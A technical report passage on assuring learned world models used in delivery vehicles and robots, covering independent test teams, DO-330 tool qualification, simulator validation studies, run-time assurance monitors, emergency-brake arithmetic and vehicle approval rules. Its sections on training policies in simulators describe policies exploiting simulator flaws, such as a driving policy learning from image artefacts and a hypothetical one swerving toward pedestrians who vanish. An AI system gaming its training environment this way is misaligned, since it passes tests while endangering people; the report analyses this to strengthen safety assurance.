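**People outside the training team collect the test data and withhold it.** They choose the scenes from the requirements and the hazard assessment, not from the catalogue of existing recordings, and film them on streets the developers haven't used. The developers submit a frozen model and receive the results, but never the recordings. This removes the shared dataset. New footage is better than public video, which the model may have seen in training. (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis without 154 of its 568 questions because the answers might have leaked.)

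Both teams still work from the same requirements, so the tests will also miss any hazard that they omit. The developers can also learn about the withheld scenes from repeated test results. If they retrain after every failure until the model passes, they gradually fit it to the test, so the testers should replace some of the scenes for each release.

**Different sensors establish what happened.** The vehicle has cameras and radar. The testers could add a laser scanner, position transmitters on the pedestrian dummies, and a camera on a lamp post with a view behind the van. Verification would then no longer share cameras with development. It also wouldn't share an encoder or labels, provided that the testers don't process the new data with the maker's labelling network.

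The viewpoint is as important as the type of sensor, since a van that hides a child from a camera on the vehicle also hides the child from a laser scanner there. Heavy rain can degrade both sensors. The extra equipment also adds its own errors. At 30 kilometres an hour, a clock error of a tenth of a second puts the vehicle's measured position off by 83 centimetres, more than the half-metre limit on the model's predictions.

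The test team can block a release, since no version is deployed without its signature. The team's head reports to someone other than the head of development. If a senior manager overrules the team, the reasons are recorded. DO-178C gives this kind of authority to quality assurance but not to the people who verify the software, and the maker should give it to both.

This step deals with the pressure that the 737 MAX inquiries described. It does nothing about technical blind spots, because the testers may share the developers' training and their beliefs about which streets are difficult. The testers also still depend on the company for their jobs. If they could report directly to someone outside the company, a concern would be less likely to stop where the Boeing representative's did in 2016.

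**An outside assessor reviews the whole arrangement**, even if the law doesn't require one. The assessor's most useful task is to question the requirements and the hazard list, because the other three steps depend on them being correct. JATR is a good precedent because it included nine foreign authorities and NASA, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the 737 MAX.

An outside assessor shares fewer of the maker's assumptions but depends on the maker for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. The maker probably also pays the assessor. The assessor should therefore see the failed tests as well as the final results, keep a small set of scenes private, and rerun a sample of the maker's tests, much as the FAA's inspectors alternated with Boeing's. An outside assessor would still share beliefs that the whole industry holds. Hiring another assessor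 wouldn't help if every company and every assessor relied on the same public encoder to find pedestrians.

The maker can also check the test team with a deliberately flawed model. The developers could train a copy of the world model without any recordings of parked vans and submit it as an ordinary release, telling only the outside assessor. If the test team passes it, the team still has the blind spot that the procedure was supposed to remove. If the team blocks it, that is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because the test covers only flaws the developers can think of.

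## Qualifying a world model that is used to train or test another system

The level A rating for the delivery vehicle's world model applies only to the copy on board. The copies the maker uses to train and test the driving policy are tools, and DO-178C has a separate rule for tools.

### The rule for tools

A flight-software team has to qualify a tool only if the tool takes over some of the work the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, requires such a tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it takes over. A compiler usually doesn't need to be qualified, because the team tests the program it produces.

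The amount of evidence depends on the damage a faulty tool could do. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the three criteria:

- **Criterion 1** covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so a fault in the tool could insert an error. An example is a program that generates the flap code from a diagram.
- **Criterion 2** covers tools that could miss an error, when the team also uses the result to justify skipping some other check. For example, a tool might prove that the flap code never divides by zero, and the team might then run fewer tests with abnormal inputs.
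- **Criterion 3** covers tools that could miss an error but replace only the check they perform. An example is a program that checks whether source code follows the company's coding rules.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
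| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, lists the objectives for each TQL. At TQL-5, the team mainly states what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it on the computers where the team will use it. TQL-4 adds a description of every function in the tool, verification against that description, and more detail about the tool's design. According to Pothon, TQL-4 requires this extra work because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them.

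DO-330 also divides the work of qualifying a tool between its developer and its user. The user has to validate the tool for its intended use, even if the developer has tested it thoroughly. A vehicle maker that licensed a world model from another company therefore couldn't rely on that company's evidence alone.

### One network, two classifications

Criterion 1 applies when the maker trains the driving policy in the world model, because the model's errors can enter the policy's weights, which run in the vehicle. The training program writes the weights, but it computes them from the world model's output, so an assessor should treat the two as one tool. The policy chooses the manoeuvres, and an error in it could kill people just as a wrong prediction by an onboard world model could. The policy is therefore level A, and its training tool is TQL-1.

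The objectives for TQL-1 closely resemble those for level A software, and a world model can't meet them because it has no low-level requirements. The maker's only realistic option is to verify the policy that the world model helped produce, as flight-software teams verify the output of their compilers.

A simulator used only for testing can fail to reveal an error in the policy but can't insert one. If simulated tests replace track tests of the same scenes, criterion 3 and TQL-5 apply. If the developers also use good results to justify skipping something else, such as a review of the policy's training data, criterion 2 and TQL-4 apply. If they retrain the policy on the simulated scenes it failed, the simulator also affects the policy's weights and falls under criterion 1, even if it previously met criterion 2 or 3.

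A world model could plausibly reach TQL-5, because that level doesn't require examining the tool's internals. But TQL-5 suits tools such as code checkers, which engineers can test on small programs with known answers. The maker of a simulator could easily write the requirement that it show a collision whenever there would really be one. Validating that requirement would be hard, because nobody knows what the pedestrian in a recorded street scene would have done if the vehicle had kept going.

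EASA took a similar position on AI tools in a paper for a September 2026 conference. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

For the test simulator, this exemption covers the failures it finds but not the safe drives. If the simulator shows the vehicle hitting a pedestrian, the maker can restage the scene on a track with a dummy to check whether the collision is real. Fully verifying 10,000 simulated safe drives, however, would mean driving all 10,000, so the simulator would save no work. A maker can therefore use an unqualified world model to look for failures, but needs separate evidence before treating the absence of failures as a reason to release the policy.

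### How aviation qualifies pilot-training simulators

The way aviation regulators qualify flight simulators may suit world models better than DO-178C. They qualify the full-flight simulators that airlines use to train pilots mainly by comparing them with the real aircraft, regardless of what code the simulators run.

The evidence goes into a qualification test guide, which lists for each test the manoeuvre and conditions, the data recorded in the real aircraft, the simulator's response to the same control inputs, and the largest difference allowed. Under US rules, a simulated normal take-off may differ from the recorded one by up to 3 knots in airspeed, 1.5 degrees in pitch and 20 feet in height. When the wheel brakes are used to stop the aircraft, the stopping distance may differ by up to 10% or 200 feet, whichever is smaller, for distances up to 4,000 feet. Pilots also fly the simulator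 and judge it, and its operator repeats the tests for as long as the simulator is in use.

The delivery vehicle's maker could write such a guide without explaining what the model's weights do. The vehicle needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour on a dry road, so a 10% tolerance would allow the model's predicted stopping distance to be off by 0.7 metres. Other tests could cover wet roads, steering around a parked van, and radar returns from a dummy crossing at walking pace.

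EASA changed its own version of this system in July 2026. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* reports that regulators used to sort simulators into fixed types and levels. Under the new framework, each device gets a "capability signature", a standardised description of its technical capabilities and fidelity. Training organisations may then choose a device to suit each training task.

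This would be a sensible approach for learned simulators, which can do one task well and another badly. The maker's world model might qualify for testing how the policy brakes for a stationary obstacle but not for testing how it passes parked vans. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in a Stanford policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, that safeguards should depend on where and how people use a world model. Developers increasingly combine different kinds of world model in one network, so rules tied to a model's category would soon be out of date.

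However, a test guide covers only the manoeuvres it lists. For years, US simulator tests for stalls concentrated on the approach to a stall. The FAA added requirements for full stalls in 2016, when airlines were preparing to train pilots in them. An aircraft simulator can still use the equations of flight for conditions between the tested manoeuvres. A world model has no such equations, so good results for braking at 20 and 40 kilometres an hour don't guarantee a good result at 30.

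Rare encounters with people are even harder to check. A take-off has one correct airspeed trace for given control inputs, but a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, so the guide would have to include a comparison of how often each happens in the simulator and on the street. For an event such as a child running out from behind a van, the maker may have no recordings to compare with the simulator.

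A pilot who practises in a simulator for a few hours already knows how an aircraft behaves, whereas a policy may train for millions of simulated hours with no other information about the world. Training also rewards the policy for anything that raises its score, including exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

### What Waymo and Wayve have published

Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February. The model is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and generates both camera images and lidar (laser scanner) data. Engineers can change the vehicle's actions, the road layout, the behaviour of other road users, the weather or the time of day. They can also rerun a recorded drive to test whether the vehicle could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

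Because Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of video, the model can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This makes the simulator less dependent on Waymo's own recordings, but these are also the scenes where Waymo has the least data to check it against. The announcement shows many examples but gives no figures for how closely simulated drives match real ones.

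The British company Wayve makes a series of driving world models called GAIA. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that the latest, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was pretrained on ten times as much data. It can generate dangerous variations of ordinary scenes and show the same scene as different vehicles' cameras would see it. Wayve says early studies found that simulated tests closely mirror real driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests by a factor of five.

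The fall in rejections suggests that more of the generated tests are usable, but it doesn't show that their results for a policy are correct. DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project in which Wayve and the University of Warwick are trying to validate world models for safety evaluation, may provide better evidence.

### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

Google DeepMind has published a direct comparison between a world model and reality for robot arms. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model made by further training the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model takes the first images from the robot's four cameras and a planned series of arm positions, and generates what the cameras would show next. A policy reacts to those images, and its next movements go back into the model.

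The team tested eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The team then compared the results with those of real trials. It ran more than 1,600 real trials over the whole study.

The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also made the scenes less familiar by editing the first image, then built those scenes in reality. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would hurt performance the most, a new background less, and extra objects on the table the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

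To measure ranking, the team used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) × sum over i of max over j of |R(i) − R(j)| × wrong(i, j)

Here n is the number of policies, R(i) is the real success rate of policy i, and wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A score of zero means a perfect ranking. Ranking the four kinds of unfamiliar scene in the same way gave a score of 0.06.

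Neither this score nor the correlation shows whether the predicted failure rates are right. Suppose three driving policies fail in 1, 2 and 4 of every 1,000 dangerous scenes, and a simulator predicts 1, 2 and 4 in every 10,000. The ranking and the correlation are both perfect, but the simulator understates the failure rates tenfold. A developer could rely on it to choose between the policies, but an assessor could not rely on it to decide whether the best one is safe enough.

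DeepMind's simulator underestimated performance, which is the safer error, but there is no reason to expect every model to do the same. The study is also too small to estimate the rate of rare failures well. By the rule of three, even 80 real trials without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails less than about 4% of the time.

A maker can correct some of the error by running a sample of scenes both ways:

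corrected failure rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the delivery vehicle passes too close to a dummy in 2% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 scenes that the maker also stages on a track, it passes too close ten times on the track and six times in simulation. The average difference is 2 percentage points, and adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 4%. The method would probably fail for collisions because there would be too little data. If the vehicle hit nothing in any of the 200 track runs, the real collision rate in such scenes could still be as high as 1.5%.

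The simulator was more useful for finding hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. But the simulator also produced some false events, such as a video in which an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

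### When a policy trains and tests in the same model

Suppose the delivery vehicle's world model sometimes makes a pedestrian disappear when the vehicle swerves sharply. Swerving towards people will then prevent collisions during training, and the policy may learn to do it. If the maker tests the policy in the same model, the pedestrians disappear again and the policy passes.

The difficulty is easier to see if the simulated score has two parts:

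simulated score = true score + the model's error for that policy

Training in a world model searches for the policy with the highest simulated score, so it favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. Testing in the same model repeats the same error, and running more tests doesn't reduce it because the error isn't random.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that exploited flaws in its simulator. The team, from the driver-assistance software company comma.ai, first used a simulator that redraws recorded images from a slightly different position. The flaws in these images became more visible as the simulated car strayed further from the human driver's path. The policy learned to use them as a clue to the right action, but they are absent on a real road. To prevent this, the team added noise that limited the information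 reaching the policy's decision-making part to about 700 bits.

They also trained a policy inside a learned world model, which had different weaknesses. When they commanded the car to drift half a metre sideways, the model showed only part of the drift. The model also takes as input some information about how the recorded drive ended, and it steers the scene towards that ending. In one example, it turned a traffic light green. This helps a policy learn to recover from mistakes, but a test simulator that steered every drive towards a human driver's safe ending would hide failures.

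Goff and colleagues tested their policies elsewhere, in a hand-built simulator called MetaDrive:

| Training method | Stayed in lane | Changed lanes | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that best matched the recordings drove worst by far, so a maker can't replace simulated driving with a comparison against recordings. The policy trained in the world model then steered real cars on about 40,000 trips. Drivers kept it switched on for 52% of the distance, slightly more than for the policy trained on redrawn images. This shows that it was useful, but it is weak evidence of safety because the drivers were supervising and a conventional system controlled the speed.

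A second simulator can be inaccurate and still useful if its errors are different from the first one's. Suppose the policy that passes vans at full speed would hit 100 people for every million vans it passes, but the maker's world model shows no collisions. A hand-built simulator in which people step out at half the real rate would show about 50 per million, which is enough to expose the problem. Another learned model may not be different enough, because separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

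An assessor should ask what the policy, the training simulator and the test system share. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using the company's Foundation Model for simulation, alongside an evaluation system called the Critic that stress-tests the driving software. Sharing a network between such components saves work, but if the network models a situation badly, the error may affect all of them.

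Track tests remain necessary even with two simulators. The maker should restage some of the drives that the policy passed, as well as those it failed, because the dangerous errors are false passes. Good candidates are drives where the two simulators disagree and drives where the policy makes a manoeuvre that human drivers rarely make, since an unusual manoeuvre may score well because of a flaw in the model.

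### What vehicle rules ask of virtual tests

ISO 26262 has its own version of tool qualification. The maker rates whether a faulty tool could affect safety and how likely someone is to notice the fault, and these ratings determine how much evidence the tool needs. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applied this rule to NuSMV, a program that checks formal models. The team treated NuSMV as a black box and tested it on a subset of all possible cases, which they judged sufficient. That is reasonable for a program that applies fixed logical rules, but a world model that gets some street scenes right may still get others wrong.

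The EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems comes closer to what a world model needs. A maker that wants credit for virtual tests must show that its simulation is credible in five respects:

| Property | What the maker has to show | For the delivery vehicle's world model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it | Possible, if the maker admits what is missing |
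| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Possible for braking and steering, hard for rare encounters |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound | Possible for the code, not for the weights |
| Usability | That the people running it have the right training and experience | Possible |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the assessment of this system in its ODD | Separate evidence for each kind of test |

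These checks fit a learned simulator better than DO-330 does because they put more weight on comparison with real data, but they don't solve the problem of measuring accuracy where data is scarce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* suggests questions to ask in the meantime, including where the model stops being reliable and whether anyone has independently tested how well its results transfer to reality.

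The answers apply to one version of the model. Under DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are unchanged. After a change, the team uses an impact analysis to determine which evidence is still valid. For a conventional tool, engineers can often show that a change affects only one function. But retraining a world model can alter every weight, so the maker would have to repeat the whole comparison with real data, including the scenes the retraining was not meant to affect.

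## Putting a conventional safety system around the model

A maker that can't show its world model is good enough for level A can add a second system that keeps the machine safe when the model is wrong. This is called run-time assurance. A complex component proposes actions, a simple and conventionally verified monitor checks whether the machine is approaching a limit, and an equally well verified backup takes over before the machine reaches it. Some jets have a system of this kind that rolls the wings level and pulls up only if it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground.

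### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Control engineers described this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller with strong safety evidence protects a machine from a faster or more capable one. ASTM International, a standards body, developed the idea into F3269, a standard first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the parts in the revised version:

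- An **input manager** checks sensor data before the other safety components use it.
- A **safety monitor** looks for misbehaviour, either in the complex component's output or in how the whole machine is moving.
- A **recovery function** keeps the machine in a safe state, perhaps with much lower performance.
- A **switch** passes control from the complex component to the recovery function.

The recovery function can be crude. In a German project on cargo drones, the system ends the flight if a drone crosses a boundary, so that the drone can't reach a populated area.

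The designer must check that, in every condition where the complex component operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the machine safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. The boundary at which the monitor acts must also leave enough time for the recovery to work. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) worked through such boundaries for the automatic landing of a hypothetical electric aircraft in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA.

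Run-time assurance is attractive for learned components because nobody has to explain the weights. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends it because nothing in a learned component's source code traces to a requirement. The monitor limits the harm that unintended behaviour can do without removing the behaviour itself.

The maker still has to meet level A. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level that the complex component would otherwise have needed. The scope of ASTM's revised standard, published in November 2021, leaves the safety assessment to set that level, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021). For the delivery vehicle, level A would apply to a few pages of ordinary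 code that can meet it.

### How a second system can change the level

ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows a lower level for one component if another, independent component would have to fail as well before the accident could happen. Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, set out the rule while the 2010 edition was in draft:

| Worst failure | Without independence | First option | Second option |
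|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Level A | One component at A, the others no lower than C | Two at B, the others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | Level B | One component at B, the others no lower than D | Two at C, the others no lower than D |

Each of the other components must also have the level that matches the worst harm it could cause alone. Integration work stays at the top level. A company can't apply the rule repeatedly, for example by splitting level A into two Bs and then each B into two Cs.

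The components must be independent in their requirements, their design, or both, depending on what the company claims. A second copy of the same computer isn't independent, because it would contain the same mistakes.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2010 edition allows the combination of A and C, and suggests level C for a learned component and level A for its monitor or backup. That would lower the delivery vehicle's world model to level C, the highest level the draft machine-learning standard covers. However, *ARP4754A → ARP4754B*, a summary by the training company AFuzion, lists changes to level assignment in the current edition, so the maker should check that edition's rule first.

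F3269 is more permissive because it allows the complex component to have no assurance. An assessor who wants the rigour applied to airliner software should hold the world model to at least level C.

EASA's position might seem to rule out this approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine-learning constituents that contain items at level A or B. EASA also requires a learned component to meet its assigned level in full, with no reduction simply for being part of a larger system.

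This forbids using checks or redundancy inside the machine-learning constituent to lower its level. Suppose the safety assessment assigns level C to the vehicle's whole constituent. The maker can't justify developing the encoder to level D by arguing that the prediction heads might expose its mistakes. Nor can it replace the constituent with two networks at level D, although the ordinary rule would allow two independent Ds for a major failure. But if a separate level A brake outside the constituent prevents the same accident, the wording does not clearly forbid using that to justify level C in the first place. EASA could take a stricter view, since the function as a whole would still be level A, so an aircraft maker should settle this with the agency before basing a design on it.

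The independent component should be conventional. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which the FAA published but did not adopt as policy, gives an example: a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, and a flight management system combines the results. According to the paper, requirements on a network can't prevent a wrong answer to a valid but unfamiliar image, so another component may have to catch it. In the example, the flight management system reports a failure when all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

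That check would miss an error that all three networks share. Darkness could cause such an error because it affects all three cameras together and the study uses one trained model. That model's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions.

Run-time assurance is not yet a settled route to approval either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report the FAA published in June 2026, assessed it as one way of reducing risk but still called for new standards and certification processes for AI, and for more research into real-time monitoring.

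### Safety nets for networks with a known right answer

Engineers can correct every mistake a network makes if they have a complete table of right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for simplified versions of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents.

The original kind of table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight management computer has only about half a gigabyte. Small neural networks can reproduce most of the table in far less space. The team ran every entry through the networks and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a second, smaller table, called the safety net. The program checks this table first and runs a network only if the situation isn't listed.

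| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total memory | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |
| Share of memory used by the safety net | 32% | 99% |

On a desktop processor, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the real systems need only one answer per second. With the safety net, every answer matched the original table. A worse network would only have needed a larger safety net.

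The guarantee applies only to the listed situations. The program rounds any situation in between to the nearest entry, while the original systems interpolate, so the two can give different advice. The simplified turning system also fixes the speed of both aircraft. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion situations for each group of inputs, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

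The method can't work for the delivery vehicle's world model, which has no such table. Checking every input is also impossible. Even the runway networks that Paul and colleagues used, which take a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels, have about 10^308 possible inputs if each pixel can have 256 shades.

### An emergency brake for the delivery vehicle

The vehicle's monitor can protect people without predicting what they will do. It needs a distance sensor that the world model doesn't use, such as a laser scanner, with its own processor and its own connection to the brakes. It compares the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

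stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration. Suppose t is 0.3 seconds, including one sensor cycle, and b is 5 metres per second squared on a dry road and 3 on a wet one.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.4 m | 14.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 23.5 m | 36.3 m |

At 30 kilometres an hour on a dry road, with a one-metre margin, the monitor would brake if an object in the path came within 10.4 metres. The vehicle would stop in time even if the world model predicted a clear lane or left out the effect of braking, the model's two level A failures. This holds only if the sensor detects the object at that distance, the brakes perform as assumed, and the object isn't moving towards the vehicle. The monitor's code could be almost as short as the three-condition braking rule used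 to illustrate MC/DC, so it could realistically meet DO-178C's objectives for level A.

F3269's coverage check then limits the vehicle's speed. If tests show that the sensor reliably detects a pedestrian dummy only up to 20 metres away, the vehicle may drive at no more than about 44 kilometres an hour on a dry road, or 35 on a wet one.

Level A code doesn't make the sensor accurate, though. The maker would have to measure how often the sensor misses people, especially in scenes the world model also gets wrong, because errors can be correlated even between different sensors. False alarms matter too, because at ten checks a second, one false alarm in a million checks would cause an emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving.

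### What the brake can't prevent

A parked van can hide a child from the distance sensor as well as from the model. If the child runs out five metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle still hits the child at 24, even though the brake acts at once. To stop within five metres, the vehicle would have to be travelling at about 20 kilometres an hour, and to stop within one metre, at about 7.

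The maker could add a conventional rule that reduces speed whenever something blocks the sensor's view of the roadside. Ma and colleagues argue that a world model's output should inform run-time assurance but remain separate from the enforcement of limits. In the vehicle, the maker could let the model lower the speed limit near a van but never raise it.

A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour takes about two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk 2.8 metres in that time. To rule out a collision, the monitor would have to brake for anyone close enough to reach the vehicle's path before it stops, which on a narrow pavement would be nearly everyone. If the monitor brakes only for people already in the path, the vehicle still depends on the world model to predict who will step into it.

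Where these gaps leave the brake unable to prevent a fatal collision, nothing independent guards against the world model's errors, and the argument for level C fails. Because the level applies to the whole network, one such situation keeps it at level A. To justify level C, the maker would have to slow the vehicle enough for the brake to prevent the collision, or exclude the situation from the operational design domain.

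An emergency stop can cause the delivery vehicle to be struck from behind. Suppose a car is following ten metres behind, both vehicles are travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, and the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake at 5 metres per second squared, the car hits the delivery vehicle at 18 kilometres an hour. The emergency brake also does not prevent the policy from braking hard after a false prediction, a failure that the initial assessment rated level B.

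One solution is to let only the conventional system brake hard. If that system limited the policy's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind would have more than enough room to stop, which would strengthen the case for level C. But stopping from 30 kilometres an hour at that rate takes more than four seconds, so the policy would need rollouts more than twice as long as the present two seconds, and prediction errors could grow over the extra steps.

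Stopping may put a vehicle in more danger in some places, such as on a railway crossing. F3269 requires a recovery function that leads to a safe state, and braking on the crossing may not do that. The conventional system could keep the vehicle from entering until the sensor shows enough clear space on the far side, but a person or car could still block the exit afterwards. Too much caution can also cause problems. Ma and colleagues warn that repeated waiting can cause deadlock or lead other road users to behave less predictably.

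### Safety filters inside the world model

A distance sensor doesn't help with some hazards, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of an open bag. People can recognise a spill in a picture, but a spill is hard to define with a formula. Since 2025, roboticists have developed latent safety filters, which compute the safety limit for such hazards inside a learned world model.

Developers first train a classifier on examples of safe and failed situations. It gives each latent state z a score, l(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. They then use the world model to work out whether the robot can still avoid failure from each state:

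V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can achieve

Here z′ is the next latent state that the model predicts for an action. If V(z) is negative, the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing, according to the model. For instance, a bag may still be upright but tipping too fast for the arm to catch it. When the policy proposes an action, the filter checks V for the predicted next state. If the value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the one whose predicted next state has the highest value. In practice, another neural network estimates V and adds its own errors.

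A filter that uses the model's latent state has the same form as run-time assurance, with a monitor, a limit and a backup action, but these parts are not independent of the model. If the delivery vehicle's encoder leaves out the child behind the van, the filter receives a latent state without a child and allows full speed. If the dynamics model predicts the same future whether or not the vehicle brakes, every action gets the same V and the filter cannot identify braking as safer. Even flawless filter code written by a separate team would not change either result.

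Developers can add a measure of the model's uncertainty, so that the filter also avoids unfamiliar states. This helps only if an unfamiliar scene produces an unfamiliar latent state. If the encoder turns a street with a hidden child into the latent state of an ordinary empty street, the measure won't flag it.

Under ARP4754's rule, the filter and the world model would therefore count as one component, and both would stay at level A. A second world model with its own sensors and training data would be more independent, though its errors could overlap with the first model's. A latent filter could still make the delivery vehicle safer by slowing it in situations that the distance sensor can't recognise, as long as the filter can't override the emergency brake.

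## Obtaining approval and controlling updates for vehicles and robots

DO-178C has force because an airliner design can't enter service without a type certificate, which an aviation authority can refuse. Whether an authority can refuse approval for the delivery vehicle or a robot arm depends on where the maker sells it and which law covers it. Controlling updates after approval matters just as much, because the maker of a world model will probably retrain it many times.

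### Who can refuse approval

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets federal safety standards but doesn't approve vehicles before sale. If it later finds a safety defect, it can order a recall. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives, so a world model can reach the road before any federal official has seen evidence about it. States can act more directly. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in November 2026.

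In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the other member states accept that approval. Japan, the UK and many other countries apply the same UN vehicle regulations and recognise one another's approvals under them. EU member states can vote on systems that don't fit existing rules. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says they may hold a vote on 15 December about Tesla's assisted driving system, which still needs a driver.

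Robot arms count as machinery. In the EU, the maker usually assesses its own machine, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For a few listed categories, an outside organisation called a notified body must first examine the machine or the maker's quality system.

| Product | Who decides before sale | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Aviation authority | Aviation authority |
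| Road vehicle, US | The maker | NHTSA, through recalls; states, through permits |
| Road vehicle, EU | National approval authority | Approval and market surveillance authorities |
| Machinery, EU | The maker, or a notified body for listed categories | Market surveillance authorities |

### The UN regulation and European limits

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that members of this agreement write the regulation into their own law and may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

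Regulation 185 can take effect no earlier than late January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which is wrong for this regulation.

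A maker will have to run an audited safety management system, show that its virtual tests are credible, and monitor its vehicles in service. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects UN vehicle documents.

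The UN forum is also discussing end-to-end systems, which use learned networks from the sensors to the controls. Japan's summary of the discussion, also on GlobalAutoRegs, reports a common view that Regulation 185 generally applies to these systems and that they shouldn't be a special case. Japan wants more work on explainability, so that manufacturers can find the root cause of a failure. Any resulting amendments could take years, since the forum's timetable allows until January 2029 for final drafts.

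The EU has rules for driverless vehicles, but they limit each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that limit in March, starting with automated valet parking. In one of its tests, an object crosses the vehicle's path from a hidden position, and the vehicle must avoid a collision every time. A vehicle can do this in a car park by driving very slowly, but on a street lined with vans, the delivery vehicle could do so only at little more than walking pace.

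### US plans for 2026 and after

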